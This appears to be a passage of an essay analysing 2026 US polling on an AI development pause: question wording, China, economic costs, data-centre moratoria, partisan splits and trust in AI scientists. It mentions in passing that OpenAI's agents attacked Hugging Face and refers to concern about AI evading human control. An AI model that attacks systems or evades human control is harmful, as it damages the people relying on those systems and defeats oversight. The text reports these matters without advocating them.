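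| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% to 66% | 26% to 64% | 18% to 69% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% to 21% | 63% to 19% | 49% to 30% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with AI rules | 38% to 47% | 44% to 44% | 29% to 54% |

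The ban lost two-thirds of its support when standards were the alternative. Most voters probably rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. They do prefer a ban to no regulation, but many would stop supporting it if Congress offered something milder. The Institute similarly interprets the 63% as mainly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

However, the question made standards very easy to choose. It described them as addressing extreme risks, including AI that evades human control, which in effect offered respondents the safety of a ban without the delay. Many people who want a pause want it because nobody knows how to write such a standard. The Institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the questions about a ban included no counterarguments.

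In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, though only 21% preferred a similar ban to standards. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, especially when they have nothing to compare them with. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many Americans would accept a pause.

The ban on local data centres, which was worded identically in both questions, held up better. It lost a third of its support, not two-thirds, when the alternative was data centres with AI rules. One likely reason is that AI rules don't address many neighbours' objections. In RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18% named water use as a major concern and 18% named energy use, while 14% said their top concern was a negative view of AI itself. The regulated option in the Institute's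 survey included safety requirements and worker retraining, but nothing about water or electricity bills.

The Institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails, but both options in that question allowed the data centre. When voters could refuse it, only 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the version with guardrails.

### Why the two polls cannot be compared

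The two questions asked about different policies, so they don't show that support for a pause falls from 68% to 21% once people hear about standards. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI until a regulator had written safety rules, so someone who mainly wants standards could support the bill as a way to get them. The Institute's question made people choose between a ban and standards. Its ban also covered every system more powerful than today's, while the permanent part of the bill covers only superintelligence and systems with some of its features.

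The polls also differed in timing. The Institute interviewed people on 10 and 11 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The later poll came out after a summer of security failures, which may have raised support for a pause regardless of how the question was worded.

Both organisations have a point of view. Data for Progress is a progressive firm and was testing a proposal by two progressive politicians. The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path", according to TIME, and its director, Daniel Colson, said in 2024 that its polling showed people wanted a "third way" between stopping AI and giving companies free rein. Two years later, a third way was again the most popular option in a survey the Institute designed. The result may still be right, since other pollsters also find large majorities for safety rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*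 (2026), for example, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

The Institute recruited participants through online panels that people choose to join. Data for Progress (2026) also used a web panel for an AI poll that March. Both adjusted their samples to match voters in characteristics such as age, education and past vote. These adjustments can't correct for every difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't, and the Institute's stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for those differences. The Institute says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. The 63% and 21% figures come from the same survey, and the gap between them is far too large for sampling error to explain.

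### When the price is losing to China

Opponents of a pause often warn that it would let China win. Polls that mention China get very different results depending on how clearly they describe losing to it.

In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The survey is a weak test of whether support for caution survives a sacrifice, because the careful option, as Balara describes it, did not involve falling behind. The result is still useful evidence that people favour caution in general, since Fox drew its sample at random from a national voter file.

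In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might hand the lead to China, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans took this side than the other. The polling firm had found something similar a year earlier, when the stated drawback was that American companies would become less competitive.

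Stricter rules are much milder than a pause. In September 2026, Politico asked poll respondents whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk from AI. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that respondents were split, although 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. These views can be consistent, since a country that slows down alone may gain little protection.

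An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found a smaller effect. 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits weakened when respondents were told that limits might let China lead, but those favoring rapid development were still a minority.

Many Americans do not consider the AI race very important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll that found concern about AI's speed in both parties. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% thought it extremely or very important that the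 United States lead the world in AI. Twelve percent thought the United States was ahead of China, and 36% thought China was ahead. Warnings about losing the lead may not frighten people who think China already has it, though some might worry about falling further behind.

An agreement that included China would remove most of this drawback. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. After reading the objection that China might continue without restrictions, 55% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute survey supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. But in a Fox News poll that May, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently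 on AI, while six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries.

### Slower progress, jobs and money

The prospect of slower AI progress does not put most people off regulation. *Instead of Listening to Americans*, by the pro-regulation advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 57% of voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower AI progress. In a question that did not mention slower progress, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. Mentioning slower progress may explain some of the difference, but some people also dislike "government oversight" for other reasons. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests even after reading that critics thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

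Testing is a modest request, however, and a total halt seems less popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring. Someone who hopes for a new cancer drug has a reason to prefer delay to a permanent ban.

Job losses from a pause are a more complicated drawback, because many people also expect AI to take jobs. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. They may see a pause as protecting their wages, even though it would put some construction workers and chip makers out of work. A poll that covered only the jobs a pause would destroy would therefore leave out the reason many people might want a pause.

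Still, The Argument found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, even to save jobs. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which were already the most exposed to AI. Voters may be more willing to accept restrictions when they can see who is being harmed.

None of these questions gave the price in dollars, which can make a large difference. In a 2018 survey on climate change by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 57% of Americans were willing to pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill, but only about three in ten were willing to pay $10. The comparison is loose because people would not pay for an AI pause through a monthly bill. But the drop in support suggests that approval of a free policy should not be treated as a commitment to pay for it.

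A conjoint experiment would be a better test than another poll. In one, people choose between packages of policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects support. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve used this method in 2012 to study climate agreements in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Support fell as the cost to households rose, and it increased when more countries took part. An AI version could vary the length of a pause, the effect on a family's savings and whether China joined. If the climate results carried over, China's participation would make people more willing to accept a longer pause or a loss of savings.

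### Data-centre moratoria, Italy's ban and withdrawn models

A town that refuses a data centre gives up construction work and future tax revenue, so its decision is stronger evidence than a poll response. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a project near their drinking water wells. That December, the council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a planned data centre. By early 2026, counties and townships in Georgia, Indiana and Michigan had also adopted moratoria.

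Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* describes progressives and Trump supporters turning out together against them in several states, mainly over energy costs and the environment. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Opposition was still growing in July, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*.

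These decisions show that many people will turn down money to avoid a local nuisance. They are much weaker evidence of support for a nationwide pause, since residents of St. Charles can still use a chatbot that runs in another state.

Leading Democrats have treated a pause on data-centre construction differently from a halt to AI itself. In August 2026, Axios asked possible presidential candidates about Sanders's call for a halt (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data-centre bill and declined to comment on a halt. Representative Ro Khanna of California said he supported pausing data-centre construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. These responses may reflect a judgment about what voters will tolerate, which possible candidates have a strong interest in getting right, though they may have had other reasons.

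Italy was an early example of people losing an AI tool they already used. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about the legal basis for training on such data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored access four weeks later, after giving people more information and more control over their data. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but no mass protest followed.

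Many Italians got around their country's block on ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose sharply at the same time. ChatGPT was four months old, so people relied on it much less for work than they do now. A similar block today would probably cause more disruption and anger.

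Users reacted more strongly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many were attached to GPT-4o, an older model, for its warmth, and some described its removal as the loss of a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but some of them organised petitions to keep it.

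In both cases people objected to losing something they had, so their reaction is a better guide to how the public would respond to limits on using AI than to a pause in developing it. GPT-4o's admirers might even have welcomed a pause, since they wanted their chatbot to stay the same.

### Who would feel a pause now

Households would notice a pause mainly through the economy. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4% of the economy.

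A pause would not necessarily have stopped 92% of growth. Many of the chips and machines come from abroad, so some of the lost spending would have hurt foreign suppliers. Interest rates and electricity prices might also have been lower without the building boom, which would have helped other businesses. And companies need data centres to run existing models as well as to train new ones. A pause of a few months might delay some orders, whereas one with no clear end could lead investors to cancel whole projects.

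Share prices could fall much faster than investment, because they depend on how much people expect AI to earn. In late 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. If a pause cut their value by 30% and left every other share unchanged, a fund that tracked the index would lose about 10%. The typical American family that owned shares in 2022 had about $52,000 in them, including through retirement accounts, so a 10% loss would be roughly $5,000 on paper.

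A fall in share prices would hurt, but many American families would lose nothing directly. About 42% owned no shares in 2022, and the richest tenth of households hold close to 90% of the total value. The loss would spread further if wealthier people then cut their spending and businesses laid off staff. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as large as the one in 2000 would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. She was describing the collapse of an AI boom from any cause, and a pause would not necessarily cause one.

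Older people would face the hardest choice. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But they tend to have more in retirement accounts than younger people, and less time to wait for share prices to recover. In the Pew survey, they were more than twice as likely as adults under 30 to think American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. They could therefore be the strongest supporters of a pause when it began and among the first to turn against it if markets fell.

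Most voters also have other priorities. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result. A voter who cares little about AI and a great deal about the economy would probably judge a pause by what happened to prices, jobs and savings while it was in force.

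## Whether opinion on AI is dividing by party

An AI pause that only one party's voters wanted would be at risk every time the other party won an election. So far, majorities of both parties' supporters think AI is developing too quickly in the United States, but the majority is much larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). These figures come from a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

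Neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the same poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Other polls that month differed on which party was ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. When so many people trust neither party, a small difference in the sample or the wording can change which one leads.

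### Wide gaps on speed, narrow gaps on safety

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But in *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from the same week, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they cared more about safety than innovation in AI. Labow also reports that similar shares of both parties thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

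The parties can differ by 22 points on the speed of AI development and by 7 points on safety because a Republican who thinks AI is developing at about the right pace may also want the government to test it. YouGov's figures count only people who called the risks "very serious", so the 29% excludes Republicans who thought them fairly serious.

Near-universal agreement, which tends to shrink party gaps, can't explain why the gap was smaller on one question than the other. About as many Democrats chose safety (80%) as thought AI was moving too fast (76%), so Republicans had about the same room to differ on both.

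A more likely reason is that people's views on the speed of AI depend partly on their views about China and the economy. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with countries like China highly important. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Goddard reports that Trump's voters in particular prioritize staying ahead. Trump makes the same arguments against a slowdown. He has not argued against human control of AI, an issue on which the parties hardly differ.

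On regulation, the gap is somewhere in between. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report an April 2025 survey in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, a gap of 12 points that is modest by American standards. They describe the parties as "of one mind", partly because party made no significant difference once they adjusted for characteristics such as income, age and ideology. But most Republicans are conservative and most Democrats are liberal, so adjusting for ideology removes too much of what people mean by a party difference.

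More than a year later, the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey again found a 12-point gap, this time on a formal government review of AI models, which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans favoured, according to the Star-Telegram. The two surveys asked about different policies and sampled different groups, and either difference could have hidden a real change.

### What repeated questions show

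Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked opinion since 2021 by asking Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier surveys.

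Pew has also repeated questions about who can be trusted with AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from 5,119 adults in February 2026 with answers from 2024. Axios (2026) similarly compares the reputations of AI companies over time, using its annual survey with the Harris Poll.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
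| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023: Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% | June 2025: Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024: Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% | February 2026: Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 2024: no meaningful gap | February 2026: Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% | Gottfried and colleagues |
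| OpenAI's reputation score | 2024: 1 point higher among Republicans | 2026: 12 points higher among Republicans | Axios |

The parties switched places on confidence in the government to regulate AI, rather than moving further apart. Republicans were less confident by 16 points in 2024, when Biden was president, and Democrats were less confident by 13 points in 2026. Many people probably answered based on who would be doing the regulating.

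The gap over companies is different because it is new. It may also be related to Trump, who has praised and promoted much of the industry. In the Harris survey, the gap was only 1 point for Anthropic, which angered his administration early in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republicans seem to have warmed mainly to the AI companies on good terms with the president.

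In early 2026, Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about AI itself than about whom to trust with it. In Pew's February survey, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and almost equal shares used chatbots. That same month, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded from Ipsos data that AI had not yet become a partisan issue.

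Pew's latest results on concern, from June 2026, do not show whether that has changed, because McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break them down by age and not by party. Overall, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited. This total is a poor guide to the gap between parties, since it was also 52% in 2023, when the parties were 13 points apart, and 50% in 2025, when they were 1 point apart. In the year to June 2026, concern rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Since younger adults lean Democratic, Democrats may well have become the more worried party, but this is a guess.

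A daily survey gives better evidence of a growing split. In *Support for AI Development*, a regularly updated paper, Jones (2024) asks 11 new people every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from about 1.0 in the first month to about 0.5 in the last. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidency, and support has changed at significantly different rates in the two parties.

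Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. The timing fits this explanation, but participants come from a paid online panel that doesn't perfectly represent the country, and each month's sample has only about 330 people across all parties. Navigator Research's repeated survey, reported in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), also found in early October that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall. In an earlier wave, Navigator had noted that the party gap on AI was smaller than on most other issues.

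### Experiments on party cues

None of these surveys can show whether voters are following their leaders. That would take an experiment in which randomly chosen people read that a leader supports an AI policy, while the rest read about the same policy with no name attached. The difference in support between the two groups would be the effect of naming the leader. No such experiment on AI restrictions appears to have been published.

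*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports the closest experiment. To test whether people would excuse their own party, the researchers told some participants about Democratic candidates who had used AI deceptively and others about Republican candidates who had done so. They also asked whether governments should immediately pause the development, training and use of powerful AI systems. About 41% of a group of 1,477 people, most of whom favoured the Republican Party, said yes. The experiment tests how people react to a party's misuse of AI, which is very different from a party's position on AI policy.

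The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026. When asked about a plan, attributed to Trump, to let the government test advanced AI before release, 77% supported it. In a question that named no politician, 85% supported independent audits of AI companies. The policies differ, so this does not show that Trump's name reduced support, but Republicans evidently did not need his name to support oversight.

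The ARI survey also compared statements by two members of Trump's circle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe" was preferred by 71%, and former AI adviser David Sacks's call to "let the private sector cook" by 12%. Every participant saw both names, so the results can't show whether they preferred Bessent himself or just safety.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that mentioning Trump's position could change Republicans' opinions considerably. In early 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Republicans about policies such as the minimum wage. Learning that Trump held the liberal position raised support for it by roughly 15 percentage points. A shift of that size could turn a Republican majority on AI's speed into a minority. But many Republicans have already heard Trump dismiss AI risks, so another mention might have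 little effect, as may have happened when Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky tested his messages on COVID-19.

The *Trump and AI* survey began on 15 September, the day after Trump posted that the danger of AI taking over was a hoax. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 42% were unsure about his AI policy, so many of his supporters had no firm opinion for a statement from him to change. A day or two is too soon to tell whether the post had any effect, and Trump's statements on AI have varied. According to the ARI survey, he said on Fox News that spring that advanced AI should have some safeguards.

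### Preemption and the division among Republicans

Politicians from the two parties disagreed about AI regulation before most voters had thought about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republican officials supported AI regulation less than Democratic officials did, both in general and for specific rules such as bias audits for hiring software. Republican state legislators had also been less supportive of formal regulation. But Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters under Biden, which suggests that cues from politicians were not enough to divide voters the same way.

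One reason may be that Republican voters hear two positions from their own party. The two sides have fought mainly over federal preemption of state AI laws. According to Eichen and colleagues, the moratorium on such laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have kept states that regulated AI from getting $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Tech Brew (2025) reported that by November of that year the party's populists were increasingly at odds with its Silicon Valley allies.

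Supporters of preemption tried again late in 2025, when Republican leaders in the House sought to add it to the annual defence bill. Other Republicans, including DeSantis, objected, and the final bill left it out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

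An executive order can't repeal a state law, so full preemption still depended on Congress. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, brought it back there in a draft bill in June 2026. Divisions within the parties over lockdowns were short-lived. Republican governors who had closed businesses in March 2020 were mostly competing to reopen them by May, whereas Republicans have argued with each other about state AI laws for more than a year.

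### Campaign money from the AI industry

The industry's political spending has not followed party lines either. Most of it goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Its main rival, Public First, supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Both networks have separate arms to back Democrats and Republicans.

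The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to The Intercept's tracking, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. That included $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June, so the most expensive AI fight of the primaries was between Democrats. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

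The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes this change to a backlash from both parties. In 2020, some politicians had gained by campaigning against COVID-19 precautions. If the AI industry had expected voters to punish supporters of AI rules, it would have had good reason to pay for advertisements attacking that support, but it spent little on the close races where they might have mattered most.

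### What the midterms showed

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. Anger about data centres helped them in key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The AI super PACs lost their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

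Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms. By the morning after the election, they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result, White reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). TheyVspent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. They also had many victories, but mostly in seats that their candidates were certain to win, according to White's longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Because AI groups had put so little into contested races by late October, much of the money in White's count probably came from crypto.

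These losses do not prove that voters were punishing the AI industry. Republicans did badly across the country, so a super PAC that backed Republicans in close races would probably have lost most of them whatever it stood for. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a broad coalition that opposed Trump but disagreed about which issues mattered most.

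Exit polls are better evidence because they included direct questions about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities, nationally and in every closely fought Senate race, opposed having a data centre built in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

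The parties' voters mostly agreed about data centres, but the issue may still have helped one party. Republicans in Congress could conclude that they should oppose data centres too, or that their voters will forgive them if they don't. Despite the agreement, there are already signs that the parties' voters have different priorities. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the past year. But in the AP-NORC poll later that month, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to make reducing environmental harm a priority.

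### How far this resembles spring 2020

The parties are already further apart on AI's dangers than they were on the virus in January 2020. YouGov found a gap of 24 points on AI risks, while the gap in concern about the virus was 9 points that January and 30 a year later. The questions differ, but AI does seem to have divided the parties to some extent.

The two gaps developed differently, though. Democrats were the more worried party throughout the pandemic's first year. With AI, Republicans were more worried under Biden, the parties were level a few months into Trump's second term, and by September 2026 Democrats were much more worried. People may trust the other party's president less to handle a danger, which would also fit Republicans' greater worry about Ebola under Obama. If so, the AI gap could close or reverse under a Democratic president. That is less likely if concern about AI has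 become part of Democrats' political identity.

People also have fewer ways to show which side they are on over AI than they had over COVID-19 restrictions. In 2020, shoppers could infer something about each other's politics from who wore a mask. An opinion about how fast companies should train AI models is invisible, and daily life doesn't require anyone to act on it. That may slow the spread of partisan division over AI from politicians to voters, even if it doesn't stop it.

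Opinion on AI speed and competition with China seems to be starting to split by party, as it did on masks and vaccines. On testing and human control, Republican and Democratic voters have stayed close together despite a year of disagreement among politicians, which did not happen with masks or vaccines. A pause in AI development involves both sets of issues, because it is a safety measure but also the policy to which Trump's warnings about China apply most directly. When Data for Progress asked about the Sanders–Casar proposal, Republican support was only 9 points below Democratic support, so those warnings had not yet reduced Republican support much.

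A harder test could come in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. If their leaders passed a slowdown that Trump vetoed, Republican voters would for the first time see a vote on AI split largely along party lines. In 2020, Americans had a similar partisan signal about lockdowns within about a month.

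## Whether distrust of pandemic experts extends to people who warn about AI

Republicans' confidence in scientists fell sharply during the pandemic and has barely recovered. If people who stopped believing epidemiologists also disbelieve AI researchers, they will be harder to persuade to support an AI slowdown, and a lasting law would need their support. But distrust of experts could also increase support for a slowdown, because many AI experts tell the public that the technology will be good for them.

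### How Americans rate AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center to compare Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The survey asked 1,538 adults about climate scientists in November 2023. It asked 1,555 adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 about AI scientists and scientists in general. Each group of scientists got a score from 1 to 5 on 13 items, with higher scores being more favourable.

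| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all items | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall ratings of the three groups, and their lowest score was for unintended consequences. They scored nearly as well as other scientists on having their mistakes caught. People seem to worry more about where AI research is leading and whether the researchers share their values than about whether the researchers are competent.

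Liberals rated all three groups more highly than conservatives did, but the gap was far smaller for AI scientists. In 2025 ideology explained only 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general. If distrust of health experts had simply spread to every kind of scientist, conservatives should have rated AI scientists far lower than liberals did. The study compared people by ideology, not party, though the two overlap heavily.

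The gap for AI scientists had also shrunk, from 0.48 in February 2024. Their average rating hardly changed, so conservatives probably became a little more favourable towards them and liberals a little less. Trump had returned to office a month before the second survey, and Republican support for AI development rose above Democratic support around the same time.

The study's closest measure of vaccine scepticism is the use of alternative health media. In 2025, people who used more of it gave lower ratings to scientists in general, but not to AI scientists. In 2024, heavier users gave lower ratings only to AI scientists. These inconsistent results are weak evidence that vaccine scepticism is linked to distrust of either group.

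The label "AI scientist" is also too broad, since it covers both Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and an engineer building the next chatbot. Someone who gives AI scientists a low score for unintended consequences may well agree with Hinton, so the ratings can't be read as distrust of warnings. They also predate the warnings of September 2026.

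### Trust in science and support for AI rules

Nobody appears to have published a study of the same people's views on both AI regulation and lockdowns or vaccines. Each available study covers only part of the question.

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. After adjustment for party, education and other factors, the most optimistic people were about one point less concerned about AI than the most pessimistic, on a seven-point scale, and about 1.3 points more supportive of developing it. The question measures optimism about science more than trust in scientists, and the survey did not cover support for regulation. Still, the results suggest that a person who lost faith in science in 2020 would, if anything, be more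 wary of AI.

Similarly, *Attitudes towards AI*, a study of personality, found that people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories view AI more negatively. Such people also tend to distrust institutions in general, and some conspiracy theories are about AI itself, such as the idea that powerful people want to replace certain individuals with machines.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined support for AI restrictions using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Among people with similar trust in AI companies and in the technology, those who trusted government more also supported slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems more. Since trust in government is low, that looks like bad news for AI restrictions.

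But in the simple correlation, people who said they trusted governments on AI were less likely to support a slowdown (−0.28), because they usually trusted the companies too. Someone who distrusted everybody involved, as many critics of the pandemic response do, was therefore more likely than average to want AI slowed down. The positive effect on support for a slowdown also fell by more than half when the researchers used only the one question about trust. The measure's other two questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

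The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March 2026. In the survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Even among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% wanted more regulation. Most Republicans therefore favoured more AI regulation, even though Republicans had lost a great deal of confidence in scientists. But the published results don't cover vaccines or trust in scientists, and the Republicans who distrust scientists could be mostly among the 47% who didn't say the government had done too little. The centre also surveys people about vaccines, so it could test this by asking the same people both sets of questions.

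### Warnings from companies that build AI

Health officials spoke for the state, and a governor could turn their advice to close restaurants into an order. Restaurant owners then lost income while the officials kept their salaries. Amodei can't order anyone outside Anthropic to do anything, and his company would be among the first restricted by a legal slowdown. People tend to believe a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, as they would believe a tobacco executive who said that smoking kills.

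Commentators disagree about whether AI warnings hurt the companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's extraordinary power. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, takes almost the opposite view, citing airlines, which learned that mentioning customers' fears about them was worse for them than silence because it made customers think of the danger. Both could be right about different audiences. The same warning might impress a bank choosing software and make a parent uninstall a chatbot.

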